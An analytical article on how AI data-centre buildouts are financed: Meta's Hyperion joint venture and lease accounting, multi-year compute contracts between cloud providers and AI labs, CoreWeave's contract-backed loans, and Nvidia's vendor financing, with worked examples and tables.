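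Meta clearly meets the second condition. In March 2026 it put its maximum exposure to loss from Hyperion at $45.99 billion, made up of its stake, its future contributions, the first four years of rent and the full guarantee. Whether it must consolidate Hyperion therefore depends on which activities matter most. Meta concluded that these are decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual buildings, and that it has no power over them. On that basis it does not consolidate Hyperion, even though it manages the construction and the property.

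A fair objection is that only Meta decides whether to renew, and nobody has to remarket the campus as long as it does. Meta therefore determines whether the remarketing power it lacks is ever used. Meta's answer, implied in its filing, is that the campus's long-run value depends on what happens after Meta leaves, when the other owners would be in charge.

Meta said the accounting treatment of the arrangement required significant judgement. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, listed the arrangement as a key audit matter in Meta's 2025 annual report, and calls this a warning. Auditors use this label for the items that needed their hardest judgements, and it does not mean that EY rejected the treatment.

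Even if Meta consolidated the venture, some of the outside money might not count as debt on its books. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* explains that private lenders in such deals often buy equity in the venture's holding company, using money they have largely borrowed elsewhere. The law firm says this lets hyperscalers raise large sums without adding debt to their balance sheets.

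### How much of the lease counts

Most measures of a firm's debt leave out the liability for an operating lease. The size of that liability depends on two rules:

- A tenant counts the rent for renewal periods only if it is reasonably certain to renew, which is a much higher bar than an even chance.
- A tenant counts a payment under a residual value guarantee only if it is probable that it will have to pay.

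Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60% chance that it will renew its lease in 2033. Renewal is then not "reasonably certain", so Meta records four years of rent and leaves out the other 16. Suppose also that if Meta leaves, there is a 50% chance that the campus will be worth less than the threshold. The chance of a guarantee payment is then 20% (half of 40%), which is not "probable", so Meta records nothing for the guarantee.

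The lenders are covered whether or not Meta renews its leases. If it renews, the rent keeps coming. If it leaves, a sale or a new tenant repays them, and Meta makes up the difference if the campus has lost value. This protects the lenders as a loan to Meta would, but each of Meta's promises is too uncertain on its own to be recorded in its accounts. Flat rent for the full 20 years would total about $62 billion, and Meta will record less than $11 billion when the leases begin.

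The guarantee also complicates the lease's classification. The present-value test for a finance lease counts both the rent and any residual value the tenant guarantees, however unlikely the tenant is to pay it. At 6% interest, four years of Hyperion rent has a present value of about $10.7 billion, and a $20 billion guarantee falling due in 2033 would add $16 billion. Together they come to 98% of the $27 billion cost, above the usual 90% threshold for a finance lease.

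Meta nevertheless called the leases operating leases when it announced the deal, and it did not show the calculation in its first-quarter filing. The conditions attached to the guarantee may explain the classification, or the finished campus may be worth much more than it cost. Firms settle the classification only when a lease begins, and the Hyperion leases begin in 2029. If these turned out to be finance leases, Meta's capex figure would include the repayments. The lease liability would stay about the same size, because it includes the guarantee only if a payment is probable.

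### The same campus, owned and shared

The accounts may show little of the risk. For example, a firm might need a $10 billion campus and be able to borrow at 5% a year.

In the first case, the firm borrows the $10 billion and builds the campus itself. Four years later, demand for AI has collapsed, the firm no longer needs the campus, and a buyer will pay only $4 billion for it. The firm has lost $6 billion on the campus and paid $2 billion of interest, so four years of use have cost it $8 billion.

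In the second case, outside investors put $8 billion into a joint venture and the firm borrows $2 billion to buy the other 20%. The firm rents the campus for $1.1 billion a year, a ratio of rent to cost similar to Hyperion's, and guarantees that the campus will be worth $8 billion when the lease ends. By then the firm has paid $4.4 billion in rent and $0.4 billion in interest. The venture sells the campus for $4 billion, so the firm pays the other $4 billion under its guarantee. The venture has collected $12.4 billion from the rent, the sale and the guarantee, and the firm's 20% share is about $2.5 billion. The firm's net cost is about $8.3 billion, including the $2 billion it invested.

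| $ billion | Owned outright | Joint venture with guarantee | Joint venture without guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm's own borrowing | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Lease liability at the start | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Cost to the firm if demand fails | 8.0 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| Outside investors' gain or loss | none | +1.9 | −1.3 |

With the guarantee, the joint venture cuts the firm's borrowing by four-fifths and removes the campus from its capex. In a collapse, however, the firm loses slightly more than it would as sole owner, while the outside investors still earn about 6% a year. Without the guarantee, the investors would bear part of the loss, but they would surely have asked for higher rent.

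The size of the threshold determines which of these outcomes a real deal would resemble more. If the guarantee in the example had covered only $5 billion, the firm would have lost $5.9 billion and the outside investors $0.5 billion. Hyperion's threshold starts above the cost of the buildings. If it declined evenly to zero over the 16 years, it would still be $21 billion after four years, so Meta would bear most of the loss from a collapse in the early 2030s, while the other investors would bear most of the loss from one in the 2040s.

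### What the Federal Reserve counted

Joint ventures are only a small part of the hyperscalers' commitments. At the end of March 2026, Meta had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet commenced, with terms of up to 30 years. That is three times the value of its bonds, and the Hyperion leases would account for only about 7% of the total. Meta also had $237.7 billion of other contracts it couldn't cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, networks and data centres. These had grown to $454.5 billion by the end of September, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

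The Federal Reserve's total of more than $3 trillion covers such promises at seven companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, up to the second quarter of 2026. It consists of:

- more than $1 trillion of leases that the firms had signed but that had not commenced
- more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer pays for a set amount whether or not it uses it.

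For comparison, Lichtenberg reported that the Fed governor Michael Barr expected the same firms' on-balance-sheet debt to pass $800 billion before the end of the year. The count covers the firms' own rent and promises made on behalf of other companies, such as Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's leases in Ohio and Google's guarantees for neoclouds.

The Fed warned that its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, so adding $3 trillion to $800 billion does not show that the firms owe almost five times what they report.

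The Fed's total counts future lease payments in full, so a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $15 billion. If the lease starts in three years, those payments are worth about $9 billion today at 5% interest, which is the figure to compare with a bond.

A purchase commitment also differs from a debt because the firm has not yet received what it will pay for, whereas a firm that owes $10 billion on a bond has already spent the money. If a firm agrees to buy $10 billion of chips and then no longer needs them, it still gets the chips, so it loses only the difference between the agreed price and their value by then, which could be large in a crash.

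Guarantees are even less like debt, because the Fed counts the most a firm could have to pay. If Meta had a 10% chance of leaving Hyperion with the campus worth 40% less than the threshold, the expected cost of a $28 billion guarantee would be about $1.1 billion.

But the Fed's total is too low in one respect, because it includes only four years of rent for a four-year lease, even if the tenant will probably stay for 20. Firms that switch from long leases to short renewable ones will reduce the total even if they pay just as much rent.

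Alphabet has published the largest figures of the seven for its own purchases. At the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started, for a total of more than $1 trillion. Its purchase commitments had risen by nearly $500 billion in three months to $811 billion at the end of June, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet's contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report. If the Fed counted all of the June figure, Alphabet alone made up as much as two-fifths of the "more than $2 trillion".

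Those commitments cover chips, data centres, electricity, inventory and content licences. About $200 billion of the June total was short-term. Some of the inventory is for TPU systems that Alphabet will sell, and the rest of the commitments are more like a promise to keep spending than a debt.

### "Shadow borrowing"

Researchers at the BIS, whose views are not necessarily the institution's, argued in March 2026 that joint ventures and similar deals amount to "shadow borrowing", because the obligations work like debt but mostly stay off the hyperscalers' balance sheets. In the structure they describe, a hyperscaler takes a minority stake, commits to long leases or capacity contracts and often adds guarantees. Private credit funds and other institutions hold the debt, and the rent pays it off.

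They also worried about how losses could spread. Vehicles like these may have to refinance loans as they fall due, and private lenders tend to pull back in bad times. Banks provide the vehicles with funding lines, so losses could spread to the banks too. The guarantees could also force hyperscalers to pay out in a downturn.

That last danger is made worse because the events that trigger a guarantee tend to happen together. Meta would be most likely to leave Hyperion if it needed much less computing, and other AI firms would probably need less at the same time. Few tenants would want the campus, so its value would fall, and Meta would owe the most when its own AI business was doing badly. The Fed reached a similar conclusion about companies that guarantee the value of other firms' chips. According to 樊, it thought their exposure to a downturn could be much greater than the liabilities they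 report.

Meta discloses the rent, renewal terms, threshold and maximum loss in its filing, so any analyst can add them to its debt. This is a strong argument against the idea that Meta is hiding something. But Meta does not disclose how fast the threshold falls or which "other conditions" must be met before it pays. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from $8 billion to $5 billion turned the outside investors' profit into a loss, so an analyst without the schedule can't tell how much risk Meta has kept.

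In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Susan Li, defended the partnerships as flexible, saying that they let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years and that the value of the guarantee falls over time. Li was confident that Meta would find good uses for the capacity it was building for 2026 and 2027 but less sure about 2028 and beyond, when both ventures are due to open. She added that operating cash flow was still Meta's main source of funding.

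The lease gives Meta real flexibility if it changes its mind about Hyperion while other firms still want data centres. Meta can then leave, someone else can take over the campus, and the guarantee costs Meta nothing. An owner could sell in the same circumstances, although selling a campus that size would probably take longer than letting a lease expire. If nobody wants data centres, leaving is expensive for a tenant that has given a guarantee, as it is for an owner.

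Lenders bear some of the risk. The guarantee ends after 16 years, the threshold may fall faster than the value of the campus, and lenders still depend on Meta's ability to pay. White & Case warns that tenants of older data centres may prefer to move to newer, cheaper sites instead of renewing their leases. But it also says that hyperscalers usually bear the cost of construction overruns and delays, and often pay property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

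Hyperion's debt was rated A+, one step below Meta's AA−, and paid 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to invest24. A loan covering 92% of a single campus with a four-year lease would be very unlikely to earn that rating by itself, so the rating agency must have relied heavily on Meta's promises. The lenders wanted some extra return for the terms they accepted, and each extra percentage point on $27 billion costs about $270 million a year.

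Rating agencies don't have to rely on Meta's reported debt when they rate the company itself. They generally add lease liabilities to a firm's reported debt, and they can add guarantees that they expect the firm to pay. So a hyperscaler can't escape a downgrade just by moving a campus into a joint venture. But an agency that thinks Meta is unlikely to pay under the guarantee has little reason to add $28 billion to its debt, and it could change its view just as data centres were losing value.

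## Multi-year compute contracts and the loans raised on them

Meta will use its Louisiana campus itself, but Oracle, CoreWeave and several other firms build data centres mostly for customers, usually AI labs. Before they spend the money, they want a customer to sign a multi-year computing contract. Signed contracts of this kind came to $1.57 trillion by mid-November 2026, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That total counts some contracts at the maximum the buyer could spend, so how much of it buyers are obliged to spend depends on the terms.

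### What the customer promises

A compute contract sets how much capacity the seller will provide, either as a number of chips or as the electrical power the machines can draw. CoreWeave charges $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt on four- and five-year contracts and more than $40 million on shorter ones, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the firm's filings.

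The seller usually delivers the capacity in blocks, or tranches, and starts charging for each block when it is ready. Most large contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. The big cloud providers often set a minimum total spend instead. A customer that spends less pays the difference, called a true-up.

Many customers also pay part of the price in advance. Suppose a neocloud agrees to supply 100 megawatts for five years at $20 million per megawatt a year, or $10 billion in total. The customer pays $1 billion on signing, and the neocloud takes $200 million off each year's bill.

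| $ billion | Cash from the customer | Revenue | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| On signing | 1.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Each year of service | 1.8 | 2.0 | falls by 2.0 |
| Whole contract | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 at the end |

The neocloud books revenue only as it provides the computing. Until then it records the $1 billion as deferred revenue, a liability, because it owes the customer either the service or the money.

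A take-or-pay contract protects the neocloud against weak demand, because the customer still pays $2 billion a year if it leaves half the machines idle. But the contract doesn't cover late delivery, so if only 50 megawatts are ready, the neocloud can charge for only 50.

A long delay can end a contract. OpenAI can cancel a CoreWeave order after a 30-day delay caused by force majeure (events outside the seller's control) and recover any unused prepaid fees, Cape Fear Advisors found. By then CoreWeave would have spent much of that money on construction. But customers who badly need computing may prefer to wait. When a developer was late finishing a data centre for CoreWeave in November 2025, the customer agreed to a later schedule and contract end date, according to Fortune (2025). CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract but cut its revenue forecast for that year.

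### From announcement to revenue

Companies often announce a deal before they have a contract. A letter of intent records what two firms hope to agree on, and usually neither has to go through with it. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia later warned its shareholders that there might never be a final agreement.

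The headline value of a binding contract may be only the most the customer will pay. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, over terms that run into 2029. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The full capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month, so if Anthropic cancelled as early as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards.

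Backlog is contracted revenue that a seller has not yet earned. US filings report it as remaining performance obligations, or RPO. Accounting rules generally exclude from RPO any period that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so SpaceX's RPO should include only a small part of the $120.5 billion.

Some firms also publish their own backlog figure. CoreWeave's was $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, and its RPO was $132.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*). The RPO included $10.0 billion of deferred revenue, which customers had already paid, so CoreWeave had about $122 billion left to collect. Its revenue that quarter was $3.66 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). At that pace it would take nine years to work through the backlog, but its contracts mostly last four or five years,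 so it has to build several times its present capacity to earn the money on time.

A contract can also become less binding after it is signed. In the third quarter, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments out of deferred revenue because, it said, "contracts became cancellable".

### The largest contracts

| Seller | Buyer | Size | Years | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
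| Oracle | OpenAI | about $300 billion | about five, from 2027 | Signed, with no published cancellation terms. Oracle has warned of a possible delay at one site |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion | no published end date | Signed in October 2025, with no published cancellation terms |
| Amazon | OpenAI | about $138 billion | eight for the larger part | Raised from $38 billion in February 2026, with no published cancellation terms |
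| Amazon | Anthropic | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Announced at $30 billion. Anthropic can also cancel tranches that Microsoft fails to deliver |

Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its planned share sale, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The $276 billion includes a minimum of $121.3 billion with Google. OpenAI has published no such filing. Its three contracts in the table total $688 billion, and AIStockWire found nothing in the suppliers' filings or company announcements on whether OpenAI can cancel any of them.

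Most known changes to these contracts have been increases, but OpenAI scaled back its overall plans. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. By February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030.

Delays have been more common than cuts. On 24 September Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of its Jupiter campus in New Mexico, one of the sites planned for OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report that Cape Fear Advisors cited. Oracle wanted to delay its payments if the campus isn't ready in 2028. Oracle said that such notices "do not, by themselves, establish a project delay", but traders were quoting the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Microsoft is also waiting for capacity that it rents from others, and its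 contract with Anthropic doesn't require Anthropic to pay for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

An announced deal can include much more capacity than the committed money would pay for. In April 2026, Anthropic and Amazon announced a deal for more than $100 billion and up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The minimum of $110 billion works out at $11 billion a year. At $10 million per megawatt a year, half the low end of CoreWeave's prices, that would pay for about 1.1 gigawatts. Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper to rent than CoreWeave's Nvidia machines, but hardly cheap enough for $11 billion a year to cover 5 gigawatts. Anthropic would very likely have to pay far more than the minimum to get all of the capacity.

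### The clouds' investments in the labs

Microsoft and Amazon also own parts of the labs that buy from them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services in the same agreement. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of the $34 billion in costs in one set of OpenAI's accounts went to Microsoft.

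When Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI added $100 billion to its contract with Amazon Web Services. Of Amazon's investment, $35 billion depended on conditions that OpenAI had yet to meet. Microsoft made a similar, smaller deal with Anthropic in November 2025, promising to invest up to $5 billion alongside Anthropic's original $30 billion commitment to Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

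Amazon's terms with Anthropic tie investment to computing most closely. Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in April 2026. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. The figure in the April announcement was up to $20 billion more. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When these fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements.

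*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its whole holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Most of the holding is notes that convert into shares. Amazon valued these notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day.

If Anthropic did badly, Amazon could lose a large customer and have to write down a large investment in the same quarter. Amazon has little formal power to prevent that, since its shares carry no votes and the agreements cap its ownership at 12%, though Amazon can waive the cap.

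### How much of the backlog comes from two labs

| Seller | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $553 billion, February 2026 | about $300 billion (OpenAI) | about 54% |
| Microsoft | $625 billion, December 2025 | about $281 billion (OpenAI) | 45% |
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion, September 2026 | about $248 billion (both) | about 43% |
| Google Cloud | over $460 billion, March 2026 | at least $121 billion (Anthropic) | about a quarter |

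Only Microsoft's percentage comes from the company itself, in its January 2026 results. The others are the size of the contracts as a share of the seller's reported backlog. They are rough because the dates don't match exactly and the labs have already used some of what they bought. Including Anthropic's original $30 billion would raise Microsoft's share by about five points.

For Amazon, Microsoft and Google, these contracts matter more to future growth than to present income. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 1.5% of Amazon's yearly revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of Alphabet's. If a lab failed, these three would have spent too much on data centres, but their other businesses would still cover their costs.

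Oracle is in a much weaker position. Its $300 billion contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year over five years, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in its fiscal year to May 2025. Oracle has also committed to data centre leases that last 15 to 19 years, according to FactSet. If OpenAI left when the contract ended, Oracle would still owe at least ten years of rent on buildings it had leased largely for OpenAI.

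Investors seem to treat OpenAI's suppliers as a group. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, well below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% that day and Oracle's by 6%. The lower number came mainly from a difference in definitions, since OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners and Anthropic includes them. One day's prices are weak evidence, but the fall suggests that investors doubt the labs can pay everything they have promised.

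CoreWeave has reduced its reliance on a single customer. Its largest customer accounted for no more than 35% of the backlog at the end of 2025, down from 85% a year earlier, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. That helps if one customer runs into its own problems, but much less if demand for AI falls, because nearly all its biggest customers are in the same business.

### How CoreWeave borrows against a contract

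CoreWeave has a junk credit rating and needs tens of billions of dollars for servers. It gets much of this through delayed draw term loans, in which lenders commit a total at the start and the borrower takes the money in stages as it buys equipment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of these agreements. They work broadly like this:

1. CoreWeave signs a customer and sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a subsidiary that holds the chips and the contract for that deal. The vehicle for a loan in August 2026 was called CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC.
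2. The vehicle buys the servers from the parent company. Lenders put up 60% to 90% of the cost, and the parent covers the rest.
3. The customer's payments go into the vehicle's own account. The lenders take their interest and principal first, and the parent gets what is left.
4. If someone breaches the customer contract badly enough to give a right to end it, the newer loans have a "cash trap", which stops money from leaving the vehicle for the parent.

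The lenders hold the chips and the right to the customer's payments as security. The parent company also guarantees most of the loans.

The interest rate depends heavily on the customer, and ranges from 2.25 to 13 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. At the end of 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years at 3 points above SOFR, secured by chips it will use to serve Meta, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Investors offered to lend more than $10 billion. The loan is rated investment grade, but CoreWeave is not, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

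CoreWeave had expected the loan to yield 7% to 7.5%, a little more than the 5.85% that Meta's own five-year notes pay and less than half the 17.9% that CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded in late November. The lenders do not have a promise of repayment from Meta, though. In the Meta agreement that CoreWeave has filed, Meta pays for services it receives, so lenders still depend on CoreWeave to build the data centre and keep it running. The extent of Meta's commitment in the contract behind the new loan is not public.

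The oldest loans tie repayment closely to the contracts. On two of them, CoreWeave must repay enough each quarter to keep expected contract cash at least 1.40 times the remaining debt payments and the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost. The newer loans have a fixed monthly repayment schedule.

Until August 2026, the customer contracts behind these loans lasted at least as long as the debt. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan that month was the first exception, as its lawyers explained in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The loan runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). For the loan's last two years, the lenders are counting on CoreWeave to find new customers.

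The safer these loans are, the more risk falls on the parent company. In the first nine months of 2026 CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion. About $8.0 billion of that was in the vehicles, and the rest was the parent's own borrowing or credit from equipment suppliers. The parent must also pay for its share of each deal and its overheads from whatever cash the vehicles have left over. CoreWeave paid $846 million of interest in the third quarter, 23% of its revenue, and must repay about $11 billion of principal in 2027.

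### The lender's margin of safety

The 100-megawatt contract from earlier shows how much can go wrong before such a lender loses money. Suppose the customer prepays nothing this time. The servers cost $5 billion. The customer pays $2 billion a year, which leaves $1.6 billion after $0.4 billion for rent, electricity and staff. The vehicle borrows $4.5 billion, 90% of the cost of the servers, at 8% and repays it in equal annual payments of $1.13 billion over the five years of the contract.

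The vehicle's cash is 1.42 times its loan payment, so its income could fall by about 24% before it missed a payment. The remaining $0.47 billion a year goes to the parent, which recovers its $0.5 billion investment in just over a year.

If the customer stops paying after two years, the vehicle still owes $2.9 billion. The lenders could sell the chips, and would get all their money back if two-year-old chips fetched 58% of their original price. Or they could let the vehicle rent the machines to somebody else and keep all the cash for themselves.

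| New price per megawatt a year | Cash for lenders a year | Time to repay $2.9 billion | Age of the chips by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million (the old price) | $1.6 billion | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| $15.3 million | $1.13 billion | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| $12 million | $0.8 billion | 4.5 years | 6.5 years |
| $10 million | $0.6 billion | 6.4 years | 8.4 years |
| $6 million | $0.2 billion | never | – |

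If the price falls by a quarter, the lenders are still repaid on time. If it halves, the lenders are repaid in full only if the chips keep earning that price until they are more than eight years old, and firms usually write chips off over six years. At $6 million, the cash doesn't cover the interest. The table also assumes that a new customer takes over immediately.

Lenders start with less protection when a loan outlasts the customer's contract. If the same customer had signed for only three years, the vehicle would still owe $2.0 billion when the contract ended, 45% of the original loan, even if everyone had met their obligations. Lenders can allow for this by lending less. Under CoreWeave's newest loan agreement in November, they would pay for at most 70% of the equipment. In the example, they would lend $3.5 billion, and the vehicle would still owe $1.6 billion after three years. Short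 contracts also bring in more money per year, which gives the vehicle more cash to repay the debt early.

If the customer pays $1 billion in advance, the vehicle needs to borrow only $4 billion, and its yearly cash after costs falls to $1.4 billion. That cash is 1.40 times the loan payment, so the lenders are about as safe as before, but CoreWeave has put in no money. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. It also said loans could cover 70% to 100% of the capital cost of individual deals.

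### If the buyer can't pay

The value of a contract that a buyer can't cancel depends on the buyer's ability to pay. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion in early November, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year from 30 September. It held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, enough to cover that year's payments. After that it depends on customers who have committed to spend very little. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet recognised (remaining performance obligations) in June 2026, and that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

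A lab that went bankrupt in the United States could reject contracts it had not finished carrying out. The seller would then have an unsecured claim for its losses and would have to wait with other creditors to be paid. In the example, suppose the customer fails after two years and the neocloud finds a new one at $12 million per megawatt. The neocloud loses $0.8 billion a year for three years, so it claims $2.4 billion. If unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar, it gets about $0.7 billion, perhaps years later. Any unused prepayment would reduce the loss, and CoreWeave's contracts let it set prepaid money against what a customer owes after a breach.

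Most of what a seller recovers would therefore come from renting out the capacity again. In late 2026 that would be easy after a single failed contract. CoreWeave's short contracts cost at least 60% more per megawatt than its long ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices the company described as significantly higher than those it pays under its multi-year commitments. In July FactSet found that rental rates and second-hand prices were strong even for Nvidia models launched three to six years earlier.

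These prices reflect a shortage, which the failure of a lab the size of OpenAI could help end. Few companies could take over an entire Oracle site. Oracle's capacity for OpenAI would cost $60 billion a year, almost as much as everything Anthropic has to pay in the next twelve months. After OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest buyer on AIStockWire's list is Microsoft, with contracts totalling $70.9 billion.

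The reason for the failure would matter more than its size. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic and Google, those firms would need more computing power, and Oracle could probably rent the machines out again, perhaps at a lower price. If instead customers had stopped paying for AI, or new models needed far less computing power, every seller would have spare capacity at once. The rental price could then fall to the levels in the lower rows of the table.

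Sellers would probably try to renegotiate long before a bankruptcy. Oracle would gain little by forcing OpenAI to fail, and might well accept a lower price over a longer term. A neocloud has less room to do this because of its loans. Under one of CoreWeave's older loan agreements, if CoreWeave and a customer shorten or reprice their contract, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders consent to a change. CoreWeave would have to cover the difference itself, while its other customers might be asking for the same concession.

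## Vendor financing by chipmakers

Vendor financing is any help that a seller gives a customer to pay for its goods. Carmakers, for example, have long lent money to their buyers. Chipmakers often help the neoclouds and AI labs that buy from them, because chipmakers have plenty of cash and sell more chips if a data centre goes ahead. Nvidia says it doesn't make loans, but it helps its customers in several other ways.

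Most of Nvidia's sales don't need its financial support. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) says it expects large cloud companies and other highly rated firms to keep finding their own land, power and buildings. The support goes to neoclouds and AI labs, which have eager customers but can't borrow cheaply for 20 years. The customer group that includes them bought $40.3 billion of Nvidia's data centre products that quarter, up 138% from a year earlier. Hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier.

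### Five forms of support

| What the chipmaker does | When it loses money | Where this appears in its accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the customer's shares | The shares fall in value | An asset on the balance sheet, with gains and losses in net income but not operating income |
| Guarantees the customer's rent | The customer defaults and nobody else will pay as much for the building | Mostly in the notes, as a maximum exposure |
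| Promises to rent capacity the customer can't sell | Rental prices fall below the promised price | In the notes, and later as an expense |
| Waits longer for payment | The customer fails before it pays | Accounts receivable, the money that customers owe |
| Gives the customer warrants, which are rights to buy the chipmaker's own shares at a set price | The chipmaker's share price rises, so its other shareholders give up more | A reduction in revenue |

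Nvidia had about $99 billion of shares in other companies in July, around half of them in private companies. It values most private holdings at what it paid, and changes the value only when similar shares sell at a new price or when it decides that the holdings have lost value. If a lab's business worsens between funding rounds, Nvidia may not record a loss for months.

Longer payment terms are the least risky form of vendor financing, because Nvidia offers them only to customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Customers normally pay shortly after delivery, but some with large data centre projects get between 90 days and a year. Nvidia still records the revenue when it delivers the chips, so only the cash arrives later. Customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July, up from $38.5 billion in January. The July total equals about 60 days of sales, and five direct customers owed 70%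 of it.

### Renting what a neocloud can't sell

Between May and July 2026, Nvidia introduced a promise to rent unused capacity, typically for six years, from neoclouds that buy its systems. A neocloud can withdraw the capacity at any time and sell it to somebody else at a better price. The promise reassures banks that the machines will earn at least a minimum amount. In return, Nvidia takes a share of what the neocloud earns above that minimum. "We get paid twice", Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said, according to Fortune (2026), once for the hardware and again from the rent.

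Suppose a neocloud buys $3 billion of servers, and Nvidia promises to rent them for $0.7 billion a year for six years if nobody else wants them. Nvidia also receives a fifth of any annual rent above $0.7 billion.

| Market rent, $ billion a year | Who rents the servers | Nvidia's gain or loss over six years, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Other customers | +0.36 |
| 0.7 | Other customers | 0 |
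| 0.5 | Nvidia, which pays 0.7 | −1.2 |
| 0 | Nvidia, which has no use for them | −4.2 |

At its current margin of around 75%, Nvidia would make about $2.25 billion of gross profit on the sale of the servers. If the neocloud couldn't have bought them without the promise, Nvidia still gains overall if the rent falls by half, and loses only if it falls below about $0.33 billion, a third of the original price. But if the neocloud would have found the money elsewhere, or another customer would have bought the same scarce chips, Nvidia would have made the gross profit anyway and the promise adds only risk.

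In July, Nvidia's promises to pay for computing capacity that neoclouds cannot sell came to $36 billion. The total falls as neoclouds find other customers or Nvidia uses the capacity for its own research. Nvidia could use some of the unsold capacity itself, since it had also committed $29 billion to ordinary cloud contracts for work such as developing its open models.

### From a $100 billion plan to a guarantee

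Nvidia has proposed several kinds of support for OpenAI, including buying up to $100 billion of its shares. Under a letter of intent from September 2025, OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would buy the shares in stages as each gigawatt went into service. Critics said Nvidia was paying for its own sales, because the investment was tied to OpenAI's purchases.

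Nvidia and OpenAI never signed a binding contract on the terms of the letter of intent. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, in the same funding round as Amazon's $50 billion investment. This gave OpenAI less money than the letter had proposed, but OpenAI could spend it on whatever it needed. Nvidia can lose at most the $30 billion it paid.

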